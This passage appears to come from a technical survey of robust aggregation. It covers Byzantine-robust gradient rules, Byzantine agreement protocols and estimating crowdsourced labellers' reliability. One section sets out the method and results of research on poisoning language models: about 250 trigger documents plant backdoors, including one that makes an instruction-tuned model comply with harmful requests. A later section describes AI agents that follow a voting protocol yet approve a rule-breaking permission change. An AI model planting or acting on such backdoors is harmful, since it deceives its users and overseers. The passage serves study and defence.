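The early defences targeted large false contributions. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that an adversary can do better with small ones. Their attack shifts every coordinate by an amount within the range of honest variation. Against a coordinate-wise rule, the adversary looks for a value that a few honest workers will exceed by chance, so that these workers and its own form a majority at or above that value. With 24 adversarial workers out of 50, Baruch and colleagues put this value at 1.75 standard deviations from the mean. The adversary doesn't need to see the honest gradients, because it can estimate their mean and spread from its own workers' data.

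The same attack works against Krum. In 10,000 dimensions, two honest gradients with independent errors are about 141σ apart. A false gradient that is half a standard deviation too high in every coordinate is 50σ from the true gradient and only about 112σ from each honest one. Krum selects the false gradient because it is closer to the honest gradients than they are to each other.

In a single round, this lie is more accurate than an honest report, which is typically 100σ off. But honest errors point in a new direction each round and mostly cancel, while the adversary's error can point the same way every time. After 100 rounds, the total error would be about 1,000σ if the rule had selected honest reports and 5,000σ if it had selected the adversary's. In Baruch and colleagues' 2019 experiments, corrupting 20% of the workers halved the accuracy of a small image classifier. That figure is dated,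 but the weakness applies to any rule that treats each round separately.

Even in one dimension, an aggregate within the range of the honest values can have the wrong sign. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest gradients, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two adversarial ones, −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which is one of the honest values, but the honest mean is +0.1, so the server moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

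Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that no rule without memory can escape this problem. However many rounds it runs, some learning problem leaves it with an error of order at least εV/μ, where V is the variance of an honest gradient and μ measures how steeply the error surface curves. Their solution is *momentum*. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients,

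mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ,

where gₜ is its gradient in round t and β is slightly below 1. With β = 0.99, this averages over roughly the last hundred rounds and shrinks the random error in an honest report from 100σ to about 7σ, as long as the parameters change slowly. An adversary that keeps pushing 50σ in the same direction now stands out, and a robust rule can limit its influence.

Momentum only works if the same workers stay adversarial throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues note that their impossibility result applies to every algorithm when the adversary is mobile, meaning that it changes which workers it controls. The server also has to know which worker sent each report.

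A method's theoretical guarantee can be much weaker than its performance in experiments. Karimireddy and colleagues also propose *centred clipping*, which moves any report that is too far from the previous round's output closer to it, then averages the reports. It did best in nearly all of their tests. Their proof covers adversarial shares only up to 10%, and even within that range it allows a squared error of about 400 times the typical squared distance between two honest reports. They say they didn't try to optimise the constants, so these figures reflect the proof more than the method.

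### When honest workers hold different data

Robust rules can also fail when there is no adversary. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits in which each digit was half as common as the one before, so two digits made up about 75% of the images. Each worker computed its gradient from one image at a time. Krum and the median-based rules reached only about 75% accuracy, because the network learned only the two most common digits. Gradients from rare digits were far from the majority, so the rules treated them as if they came from an adversary.

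In that experiment, every worker had the same mixture of digits, so larger batches or momentum could have made their reports more alike. Neither helps if the workers' data differ permanently. In *federated learning*, phones or hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data, and a children's hospital will send different gradients from a hospital for the elderly no matter how long each averages its gradients.

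A small example shows why some error is then unavoidable. Suppose up to four of 17 workers are adversarial, and 13 report 0 while four report 1. If the four reporting 1 are lying, the honest mean is 0. If they are honest and four of the others are lying, the honest mean is 4/13, or about 0.31. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so any answer it gives will be wrong in at least one of them.

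Theorists now measure this with a coefficient κ. A rule has coefficient κ if the squared distance between its output and the honest mean never exceeds κ times the honest reports' average squared distance from that mean. Generalising the example shows that κ is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule, which is 0.44 when four of 17 workers are adversarial.

The popular rules are some way above this limit. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that MultiKrum, which averages the m reports with the lowest Krum scores, is robust. Practitioners had already preferred it to Krum for years. For 17 workers with f = 4, the paper's formulas put κ between 1.6 and 8.4 for Krum, and between 1.8 and 5.3 for MultiKrum with m = 13. The upper bound for Krum is only slightly lower than the 8.7 from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023). Because κ is above 1 for both rules,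 the output can in the worst case be farther from the honest mean than a typical honest report.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, work out what this means for training. They describe the differences between honest workers with two numbers. G measures how much their gradients differ even where the average honest gradient is zero, and B measures how much the differences grow as that average gets longer. Training with momentum can bring the squared length of the average honest gradient, which would ideally be zero, down to the order of

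κG²/(1 − κB²).

Without momentum, random noise in each gradient adds a second term. Momentum removes that term, but the one above remains however long training runs. Ruan and colleagues also construct cases where the error is this large, so no analysis based only on κ, G and B can guarantee a smaller error. Because of the denominator, even the best possible rule for 17 workers with f = 4 has no guarantee once B² reaches 2.25.

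Their experiments fit the theory. They trained small image classifiers with 17 workers, four of them adversarial, using four robust rules and three kinds of attack. Momentum helped throughout, but the results stayed worse than those from averaging only the honest workers' contributions. When the workers had very different data, the robust rules did worse than averaging even without an attack.

Making honest reports more alike can reduce the error. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (2026) gives several devices overlapping parts of the computation, which improves results under the robust rules it tests. DRACO, an older scheme in the same comparison, has enough redundancy to remove the effect of the attack completely. These methods suit a data centre, where the operator decides which data each machine processes, but not hospitals that can't share their records.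 A server could also check the workers' gradients against its own trusted dataset, though Ruan and colleagues point out that such a dataset is often unavailable.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

An adversary can also corrupt training without controlling a worker, by adding bad examples to the data. Language models learn from enormous collections of web pages, and anyone can publish a web page. Each document contributes a gradient when the model trains on it, so its author is in effect a source. Bareilles and colleagues cite work suggesting that attacks through gradients and attacks through data are sometimes equivalent.

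Researchers had usually assumed that such an adversary controls a fixed share of the data. One earlier study used 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the size used in the experiments below. If an attack's success depended on this share, larger models would be safer because they train on more data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens. They aimed to create a *backdoor* that would make the model write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish.

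The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack's success depended on f, the number of poisoned documents, and changed little as the poisoned fraction ε fell by a factor of about twenty.

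Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already finished its main training, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

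These results don't show that 250 documents are enough to corrupt any model in any way. The backdoors were simple, and more complex behaviour might need more examples. Further training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors planted in the main training survive the later stages that make a model helpful and safe. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading systems, so applying the constant number to larger models is an extrapolation.

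The finding is still consistent with the theory of robust means, because planting a backdoor is different from shifting a mean. A few lies can't move a mean far unless they are extreme, since the honest reports outweigh them. But clean documents contain no evidence about what should follow a backdoor's trigger phrase if the phrase never appears in them. Every document that does contain the phrase is then adversarial, no matter how many clean documents are added.

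Ordinary training averages gradients, and an average has a breakdown point of zero, so it gives no guarantee in terms of ε. The adversary can't send an arbitrary gradient, because the trainer computes it from the document's text. But even with that restriction, no theorem limits what the model learns from a given share of bad documents.

Replacing the average with a robust rule might not help. Suppose poisoned documents make up 0.00016% of the data and their gradients are 100 standard deviations from the mean in the same direction. They would add 1.6% to the variance in that direction and move the mean by 0.00016 standard deviations. A spectral filter could reasonably leave them in, since they hardly affect the mean. A stricter filter might remove them, but it might also remove the few honest documents about a rare disease or in a rare language.

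## Agreement when a source can tell each listener something different

The rules described so far assume a single receiver, or several receivers that all get the same reports. But a thermometer wired separately to two controllers can send 4 °C to one and 9 °C to the other. The controllers may then produce different outputs even if both apply the same sound rule. Sending different values to different receivers is called equivocation, and it doesn't require malice. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a faulty circuit that puts a marginal signal on a wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. Connecting every processor to the same wire therefore doesn't solve the problem. The processors have to exchange the values they received, and some may misreport them.

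### Why three generals cannot cope with one traitor

In Lamport and colleagues' allegory, several generals surround a city and must all attack or all retreat. They communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors, the adversarial sources of the story. The core of the problem is how one general, the commander, can send an order to the other n − 1, the lieutenants. A solution must satisfy two *interactive consistency* conditions:

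- **IC1:** All honest lieutenants obey the same order.
- **IC2:** If the commander is honest, every honest lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

In a control system, the commander is a sensor and the lieutenants are the processors that read it. If every general has an opinion, the generals run the procedure once with each of the n generals as commander. All the honest generals then have the same list of n opinions, and they reach the same plan if they apply the same rule to it.

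Suppose first that messages are oral, so a lieutenant knows who sent each message but can't prove to anyone else what it said. The problem then has no solution for three generals if one may be a traitor, as two scenarios show.

In one scenario, the commander is honest and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack.

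In the second scenario, the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 honestly reports an order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as in the first scenario, so he must attack here too. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the commander's order to retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. The two honest lieutenants therefore act differently, which violates IC1.

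Further discussion doesn't help, because the traitor can keep its story consistent. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments as plausible as this one have "proved" false results in this field, and refer to their earlier paper for a rigorous proof.

The result extends to larger groups by simulation. Suppose a procedure let six generals cope with two traitors. Three generals could run it by playing two of the six parts each. A single traitor among the three would control only two parts, which the procedure tolerates, so the three would satisfy both conditions. Since that is impossible, the procedure for six cannot exist. The same argument works whenever n ≤ 3f, because each of the three can then play at most f parts. Agreement with oral messages therefore requires n ≥ 3f + 1, or an adversarial share below one third.

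This limit also applies to approximate agreement. Suppose the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, and within ten minutes of the time an honest commander names. If three generals could do this, the commander could send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who ends with 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who ends with 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant whose time falls in between copies the other's decision, or retreats if the other is undecided too. This would solve the original problem, so three generals can't agree on an approximate time either.

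### Four generals and one traitor

With a fourth general, the following procedure works:

1. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order it received.
3. Each lieutenant takes the majority of the three orders it now has, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants. A missing message counts as "retreat".

Suppose the commander is honest and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 is a traitor and reports "retreat" to the others. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander and Lieutenant 2, and "retreat" from Lieutenant 3, so it attacks. Lieutenant 2 receives the same three orders and also attacks.

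Now suppose the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 2 but "retreat" to Lieutenant 3. The lieutenants report their orders truthfully to each other, so each holds two attacks and one retreat, and all three attack. If there were more than two possible orders and the commander sent each lieutenant a different one, there would be no majority. The lieutenants would still hold the same three orders, so any fixed rule for breaking the tie would give them the same result.

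With more traitors, a lieutenant who relays an order can give different generals different versions of it. Each relayed order therefore has to go through the same procedure again, with one general fewer and one assumed traitor fewer. This takes f + 1 rounds, and the number of messages grows quickly. The last round alone needs 6 messages for four generals, 120 for seven generals with two traitors, and 3,024 for ten generals with three. Later procedures need far fewer messages, but *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) proves that when message delays are unpredictable for a time, any agreement procedure whose result depends on the inputs needs a number of messages that grows at least as fast as f².

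### Signed messages

The impossibility for three generals arises because Lieutenant 1 can't check what the commander told Lieutenant 2. Unforgeable signatures solve this, because Lieutenant 2 must now show Lieutenant 1 the signed order. An honest commander signs only one order, so a traitorous lieutenant can't show a different one. If the commander signed both "attack" and "retreat", the lieutenants see both orders when they compare them. They then know the commander is the traitor and follow a rule fixed in advance for this case, such as retreating.

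With several traitors, one might reveal a second signed order to a single lieutenant at the last moment. Lamport and colleagues' signed procedure prevents this by running for f + 1 rounds and having each lieutenant add a signature when passing an order on. An order that first reaches a lieutenant in the final round must already have passed through f other lieutenants. If the commander is a traitor, at most f − 1 lieutenants are, so at least one of those f is honest and has already sent the order to everyone. This works for any number of traitors, provided honest messages arrive on time. Messages also need sequence numbers so that a traitor can't reuse a genuine order from an earlier day.

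Signatures establish who sent a message but not whether it is true. Suppose seven controllers each read a thermometer and sign the result, and four of the controllers are adversarial. The three honest controllers will end with the same list of seven readings, but four of those readings are lies, so the median can be anything. Signatures raise the fraction of adversarial sources that agreement can tolerate above one third, but the limit for accuracy remains one half.

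### Late messages

The procedures above need a deadline, after which a lieutenant can conclude that a missing message was never sent. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, studied a network that eventually delivers every message but has no limit on how long delivery takes. In their model, no participant lies and at most one crashes. Even so, no deterministic procedure that can produce either of two decisions guarantees that the participants will agree on one.

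The proof concerns open states, in which both decisions are still possible. At least one starting state must be open. Changing one participant's input at a time can turn a starting state that leads to 0 into one that leads to 1. If no starting state were open, then at some step changing the input of a single participant p would flip the outcome from a certain 0 to a certain 1. But p might crash before sending anything. The others then couldn't distinguish the starting states before and after that change, so they would have to decide the same way in both.

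An adversary that controls only the delays can then keep the state open for ever. Suppose instead that delivering some message to a participant p would settle the outcome however long the adversary waited. The outcome would then have to depend on whether p received the message just before or just after some other event. If the other event happens at a different participant, both orders lead to the same state. If it happens at p, only p's state can reflect the order, and the others must be able to decide without p in case it has crashed. The outcome can't depend on the order in either case, so the adversary can always deliver the message at a moment that leaves the state open. By doing this for each message in turn, it delivers all of them without allowing a decision.

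Agreement can still be possible in practice, and Fischer and colleagues did not claim otherwise. A procedure that makes random choices can reach a decision with probability 1, and real networks usually aren't as bad as their model. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) proposed a middle case, *partial synchrony*, in which either a limit on delays exists but is unknown, or a known limit holds only from some unknown moment onwards. The table gives the smallest number of participants for which a deterministic procedure exists.

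| Type of fault | Known limit on delays | Partial synchrony | No limit on delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Any number of faults tolerable | 2f + 1 | Impossible |
| Adversarial, with signatures | Any number of faults tolerable | 3f + 1 | Impossible |
| Adversarial, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | Impossible |

Signatures thus lose their advantage once delays become unpredictable. A signed order is conclusive when it arrives, but a lieutenant can't tell whether a conflicting order is still on its way.

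Dwork and colleagues also distinguish *safety* from *liveness*. Safety means that honest participants never make conflicting decisions or break the procedure's other conditions on what they may decide. Liveness means that every honest participant eventually decides. A procedure that works under partial synchrony must be safe even if the network never settles down. If honest participants made conflicting decisions, the network could still settle down afterward, and the procedure would have failed in a case it was supposed to handle. Delays can therefore prevent such a procedure from finishing, but they can't cause conflicting decisions.

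### Quorums

The best-known procedure of this kind comes from *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999). It is designed to keep identical copies of a service, such as a file system, on several computers, called replicas. The replicas must carry out the same requests in the same order, even if up to f of them are adversarial.

A replica can't wait for all n replies, because f may never come. A quorum, the number of matching votes needed to act, can therefore be at most n − f. Two quorums of that size share at least

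2(n − f) − n = n − 2f

replicas. Up to f of the shared replicas may be adversarial, so at least f + 1 must be shared to ensure that one is honest. This requires n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1. With exactly 3f + 1 replicas, a quorum is 2f + 1, and two quorums share at least

(2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

replicas. The 2f + 1 honest replicas can also form a quorum on their own, so adversarial replicas can't block a decision by staying silent.

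For example, with seven replicas and f = 2, a quorum is five, and any two quorums share at least three replicas, at least one of which is honest. An honest replica votes for only one request to be 12th in the order, so two different requests can't both get a quorum for that place. If a third replica becomes adversarial, this guarantee fails. The three adversarial replicas can vote with two honest replicas for one request and with the other two for a different one, giving each request five votes.

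The protocol uses two rounds of voting. One replica, the primary, gives each request a number, and the others announce that they accept it. Once a replica has matching announcements from a quorum, counting the primary's assignment as one, it sends a commit message. It carries out the request once it has commits from a quorum and has finished all earlier requests. The client accepts a result once f + 1 replicas have sent it, because at least one of them must be honest.

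The first vote prevents two requests from getting the same number under one primary. The second is needed because a primary can fail, and its replacement must find out which requests replicas may already have carried out. A quorum of commits shows that a whole quorum has seen the first vote succeed. The new primary also queries a quorum, and the two quorums share at least one honest replica, which will report that result.

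This protocol's safety doesn't depend on timing, but its liveness requires the mild assumption that message delays don't keep growing indefinitely. If a network attack cuts off three of seven replicas, the other four can't form a quorum, so the service stops but doesn't give contradictory answers. In Castro and Liskov's 1999 test, a file system protected this way was only 3% slower than a standard one without replicas.

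The guarantee still depends on the bound on f. Castro and Liskov, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), restore each replica at regular intervals whether or not it seems faulty. An adversary then has to corrupt more than f replicas within a short window, perhaps a few minutes, instead of over the system's whole life. This defends against a mobile adversary, but it doesn't help if all the replicas run the same faulty software. Castro and Liskov say that replication brings little benefit when failures are strongly correlated, because if one replica is faulty, many others probably are too.

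### Approximate agreement and missing links

Sometimes the participants hold numbers and only need to end with values that are close together. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1985) requires the honest participants' final values to differ by no more than a tolerance chosen in advance, and to lie within the range of their starting values. In each round, every participant sends its value to all the others, discards the f highest and f lowest values it holds, and averages a selection of the rest.

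Suppose three honest controllers start with 3.8, 4.0 and 4.4 °C, and a fourth is adversarial. It sends 0 to the first controller, 4.0 to the second and 100 to the third. With f = 1, each controller drops its highest and lowest values and averages the two that remain.

| Controller | Values it holds | Values it keeps | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 3.8, 4.0, 4.4 | 3.8, 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Second | 3.8, 4.0, 4.0, 4.4 | 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0 |
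| Third | 3.8, 4.0, 4.4, 100 | 4.0, 4.4 | 4.2 |

The gap between the honest controllers falls from 0.6 to 0.3 degrees. Dolev and colleagues prove that the gap at least halves in every round when n ≥ 3f + 1, so ten rounds reduce it about a thousandfold. The method also works with no limit on message delays if n is more than 5f. Fischer and colleagues' result doesn't apply, because it rules out only exact agreement.

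In a large network, participants usually hear only from their neighbours. If they can sign messages and the messages arrive promptly, agreement requires only that honest participants can reach one another through other honest participants. Without signatures, they need several independent routes. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, cite the classical result that f adversarial participants can prevent agreement if removing some set of 2f participants would split the network. Each side then hears about the other only through those 2f, and half of them can contradict the other half. If splitting the network takes at least 2f + 1 removals, agreement is possible as long as nobody can equivocate, but the participants need to know about routes beyond their own neighbourhood.

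LeBlanc and colleagues wanted a rule that uses only neighbours' values. In each round, a participant discards up to f values above its own and up to f below it, then moves to a weighted average of its own value and the rest. They show that having many routes through a network doesn't guarantee agreement under this rule. For example, suppose there are two groups of four people, and everyone hears from the other three in their own group and from two people in the other group. This network has many routes, since splitting it would require removing five people. If one group starts at 0, the other starts at 10, and f = 2, each person discards both values from the other group as extreme and never moves, so the groups fail to agree even if everybody is honest.

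A member of one of the groups needs a third neighbour outside that group. LeBlanc and colleagues generalise this requirement with two definitions. A group is *r-reachable* if at least one member has r or more neighbours outside the group. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two non-empty groups with no members in common, at least one is r-reachable. The network in the example isn't 3-robust, because neither group of four is 3-reachable.

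If adversarial participants can send different values to different neighbours, the rule works if and only if the network formed by the honest participants is (f + 1)-robust. If they must send the same value to all their neighbours, a somewhat different condition applies to the whole network. When everyone hears from everyone, the two conditions reduce to n ≥ 3f + 1 and n ≥ 2f + 1. In that case, the ability to send different values is the only reason this rule's limit on the adversarial share falls from one half to one third.

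LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient way to test whether a network is r-robust, because a direct check has to examine every pair of groups in the network. Building an r-robust network is easier, since one can start with a small r-robust network and link each new member to at least r existing members.

Participants can also contact random others instead of fixed neighbours. *Adversarially-Robust Gossip Algorithms for Approximate Quantile and Mean Computations* (Haeupler, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method in which each participant repeatedly asks three random participants for their values and adopts the median. The adversary can't predict who will ask whom. If 1% of the participants in a large network are adversarial, the paper's theorem shows that almost all participants reach a value between the 36th and 64th percentiles of the starting values. That range is wide partly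 because Haeupler and colleagues did not optimise the constants in their proof. A few participants may still end with a bad value because they happened to hear only from adversarial ones.

### Agreeing on a bad value

Even when participants agree on a value within the honest range, an adversary can have considerable influence over which one. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 participants, one of them adversarial, with honest starting values between 0 and 1. They note that the adversary could lead everyone to any value in that range by starting at that value and never changing it. This is harmless if the honest values are readings of one temperature that differ by half a degree, but it matters more if they are estimates of a company's value that differ by a factor of three.

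"The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982) requires both that all honest generals adopt the same plan and that a few traitors cannot make them adopt a bad one. Lamport and colleagues call the second requirement hard to formalise and leave it to a "robust method" of combining opinions, such as a majority vote. They argue that a few traitors can swing a majority only if the honest generals are almost evenly divided, and that neither plan could then be called bad. This argument holds if a plan's merit is just its support among honest generals. But if the generals are divided because fog hides the enemy, attacking may still be a disaster.

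Later researchers formalised part of the second requirement as *validity conditions*, which limit what the participants may decide. Most of the conditions below appear in Civit and colleagues' survey.

| Condition | What it promises | If honest inputs differ | If all honest inputs are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak validity | If everyone is honest and proposes the same value, that value wins | Nothing | A wrong value must win if everyone is honest and proposes it |
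| Strong validity | If all honest participants propose the same value, that value wins | Nothing, so a liar's value can win | A wrong value must win if they all propose it |
| Correct-proposal validity | The winning value is some honest participant's proposal | Any honest proposal can win, including the worst | A wrong value wins |
| Convex-hull validity | For numbers, the winning value is within the honest range | Any value in the range can win | The result is too low if all the inputs are too low |
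| Median validity | The winning value is close to the honest median | Extreme honest inputs have little influence | The result is close to a wrong value |
| External validity | The winning value passes a test that everyone can run | Any value that passes can win, including a liar's | Wrong values lose if the test detects the error |

*Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* (2020) uses "weak validity" for the condition that Civit and colleagues call "strong validity". The 2020 paper traces the condition to a spacecraft cockpit with four sensors, one of which might be broken. Even in that setting, the condition guarantees little if the sensors report decimals, because three working sensors will rarely give identical readings.

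Some attractive conditions are impossible to meet when messages can be late. Suppose four controllers, one possibly adversarial, want the exact average of the honest readings. Three have reported 3, 4 and 5 °C, and the fourth is silent. If the fourth has failed, the honest average is 4. But the fourth may be honest and slow, with a reading of 8, while the controller that reported 5 is lying. The honest average would then be 5, and the others can't wait indefinitely to find out which case they are in. Civit and colleagues prove that when n ≤ 3f, the only conditions that can be met under partial synchrony are trivial ones, which some fixed answer would satisfy whatever the inputs were.

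Blockchains, which are ledgers kept jointly by many computers, rely on external validity. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) explains that strong validity is of limited use for them because it guarantees nothing when honest participants propose different blocks of transactions. *Quick Order Fairness* (2021) defines external validity using a test that all participants know and that is efficient to compute. The test might check that no payment spends the same money twice. A liar's block can win if it passes the test. This is a problem when some valid blocks are better than others, for example because one puts the liar's own trades first. *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* describes a stronger version by Abraham, Malkhi and Spiegelman that also limits the probability that an adversary's value wins.

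A test can check only what its designer can specify. Castro and Liskov point out that an adversarial client can write garbage to a shared file, and every honest replica will then store it. No rule about file formats would detect a false sentence, so their protocol limits the damage by checking whether the client has permission to write.

The test becomes unreliable when AI agents carry it out. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) considers agents that vote on changes to a computer system. In its example, someone asks for a read-only account to be given permission to change a live system. Each agent checks the same evidence, follows the voting protocol and signs one vote. A quorum approves the request, even though it breaks a rule meant to keep two parts of the system separate. The agents are honest in the sense that they follow the procedure, but enough of them make the same mistake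 to form a quorum.

He and Yu therefore add two numbers to f. One, e, is a bound on how many honest agents will endorse the same invalid request. The other, u, is a bound on how many will fail to support a valid one. Both bounds hold only with a stated probability, and He and Yu propose estimating them from test data. To keep invalid requests out, the number of votes required must be greater than f + e. To let valid ones through even when the adversarial agents refuse to vote, it can be at most n − f − u. Together these require

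n ≥ 2f + e + u + 1.

With seven agents, f = 2 and the usual quorum of five, three honest agents that make the same mistake can, together with the two adversarial agents, complete a quorum for an invalid request. Raising the threshold to six would prevent this, but the two adversarial agents could then block every decision by abstaining. Adding an eighth agent solves the problem only if e stays at three. If all the agents use the same model and see the same evidence, the eighth may make the same mistake as the others, which would raise e to four.

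## Estimating each source's reliability: crowdsourced labels with spammers and colluders

A receiver who asks the same sources many questions can find out which are reliable without knowing any of the answers. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each label the same few thousand photographs as "wolf" or "dog". Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben and Chloe are each right 60% of the time, and all three make errors independently. Ana and Ben agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the photographs. Ana and Chloe also agree on 58%, but Ben and Chloe agree on only 52%.

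The receiver can work back from these three rates to the accuracies. Let pᵢ be labeller i's accuracy and sᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1 the labeller's skill, which is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who never errs. If i and j agree at a rate aᵢⱼ, then

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = sᵢsⱼ.

Here the products are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the two that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of her skill, so her skill is 0.8 and her accuracy is 0.9. This method needs many photographs. With only 625, chance typically moves an agreement rate by two percentage points, enough to make Ben and Chloe appear to agree no more often than if they were both guessing at random.

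### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene introduced the standard version of this idea in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), where they used it to combine several clinicians' classifications of the same patients. Their model gives each labeller a *confusion matrix*, a table of the probability of each answer given each true label. For example, a radiologist might call 95% of malignant tumours malignant, but also 30% of benign ones. This radiologist's "benign" is stronger evidence than their "malignant", because a benign tumour is 14 times as likely as a malignant one to be called benign (70% against 5%), while a malignant tumour is only about three times as likely as a benign one to be called malignant (95% against 30%).

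The model assumes that these probabilities depend only on an item's true label and that labellers err independently given that label. A receiver who knew the confusion matrices would choose the label c that maximises

log π(c) + Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | c),

where π(c) is the share of items with label c and xᵢ is labeller i's answer. In practice the receiver knows neither the matrices nor the labels, and estimates both with a loop called *expectation-maximisation* (EM):

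1. Guess the labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each labeller's answers with the current labels to estimate the confusion matrices, and count how common each label is.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

An item that is 70% likely to be a wolf counts as 0.7 of a wolf in step 2. No pass makes the observed answers less likely under the model, but the loop can settle on a local optimum. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) warn in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* that the result depends heavily on the first guess.

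Spammers who answer "dog" to everything do little harm to the model's results, because that answer is equally likely whatever the photograph shows and so doesn't affect the choice of label. In *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) found that about 30%, 17% and 9% of the workers in three real data sets gave the same answer every time. Deleting all such workers would be a mistake, because an honest labeller who received only photographs of dogs would look the same.

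### Weighted votes

The rule is simpler when there are two equally likely answers and each labeller has a single accuracy p for both, a special case called the *one-coin model*. The best decision is then a weighted vote, with weight ln(p/(1 − p)) for each labeller.

| Labeller | Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| Ben or Chloe | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Spammer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Consistent liar | 0.1 | −2.20 |

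If Ana says "wolf" while Ben and Chloe say "dog", the total is 2.20 − 0.41 − 0.41 = 1.39 in favour of "wolf", or odds of four to one. It would take six people like Ben to outvote Ana. With these three people, the weighted vote always follows Ana, so it is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for an unweighted majority vote.

The EM loop can find these weights. If it starts from the majority vote and has unlimited photographs, it first estimates Ana's accuracy as 0.82 and that of each of the others as 0.76. After five more passes the estimates are 0.77 and 0.64, so Ana's vote outweighs the other two combined. Further passes bring the estimates towards the true values.

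Once the receiver has identified a consistent liar, that liar is as useful as Ana, because reversing the liar's answers makes them right 90% of the time. Lies are less informative when there are more options. In *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, Ma and Olshevsky (2020) give a labeller who is right with probability p a weight of log((M − 1)p/(1 − p)) when there are M options. With ten options, a labeller who is right 10% of the time does no better than guessing and gets a weight of 0. Even a labeller who is always wrong rules out only one of the ten options with each answer.

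Burke and Klein (2021), in *Confident in the Crowd*, compared several voting rules on a simulated crowd. Most labellers were right about 60% of the time, but some were adversarial and right only about 15% of the time. Majority voting got 71% of the labels right. Weighting each labeller by estimated accuracy raised this to 78%, even though that rule gives a spammer a weight of 0.5 and an adversarial labeller a small positive weight. Probabilistic methods, which in effect use log-odds weights, did 3 to 10% better than that. Not all of that gain came from the weights, because these methods could also request more answers or consult known experts when a label was uncertain.

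How much a receiver gains from estimating reliability depends on the mix of skills in the crowd. Karger and colleagues measure a crowd's quality by q, the average of the labellers' squared skills. If a fifth of the labellers are always right and the rest guess at random, q is 0.2. Halving q doubles the number of answers their method needs per item, but quadruples the number that majority voting needs in the worst case. Their method also needs enough data. If each item gets ℓ answers and each labeller answers r items, (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² must exceed 1; below that, they found that neither their method nor EM could beat a majority vote. In their experiment, 28 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered 50 questions comparing colours. The crowd's quality was about 0.175, and their method overtook majority voting at around eight answers per question.

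### Two solutions that fit equally well

Agreement rates depend only on the products sᵢsⱼ, which stay the same if every skill changes sign. Labellers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 therefore produce the same pattern of answers as labellers with accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would if every true label were flipped, so no amount of data can distinguish the two cases.

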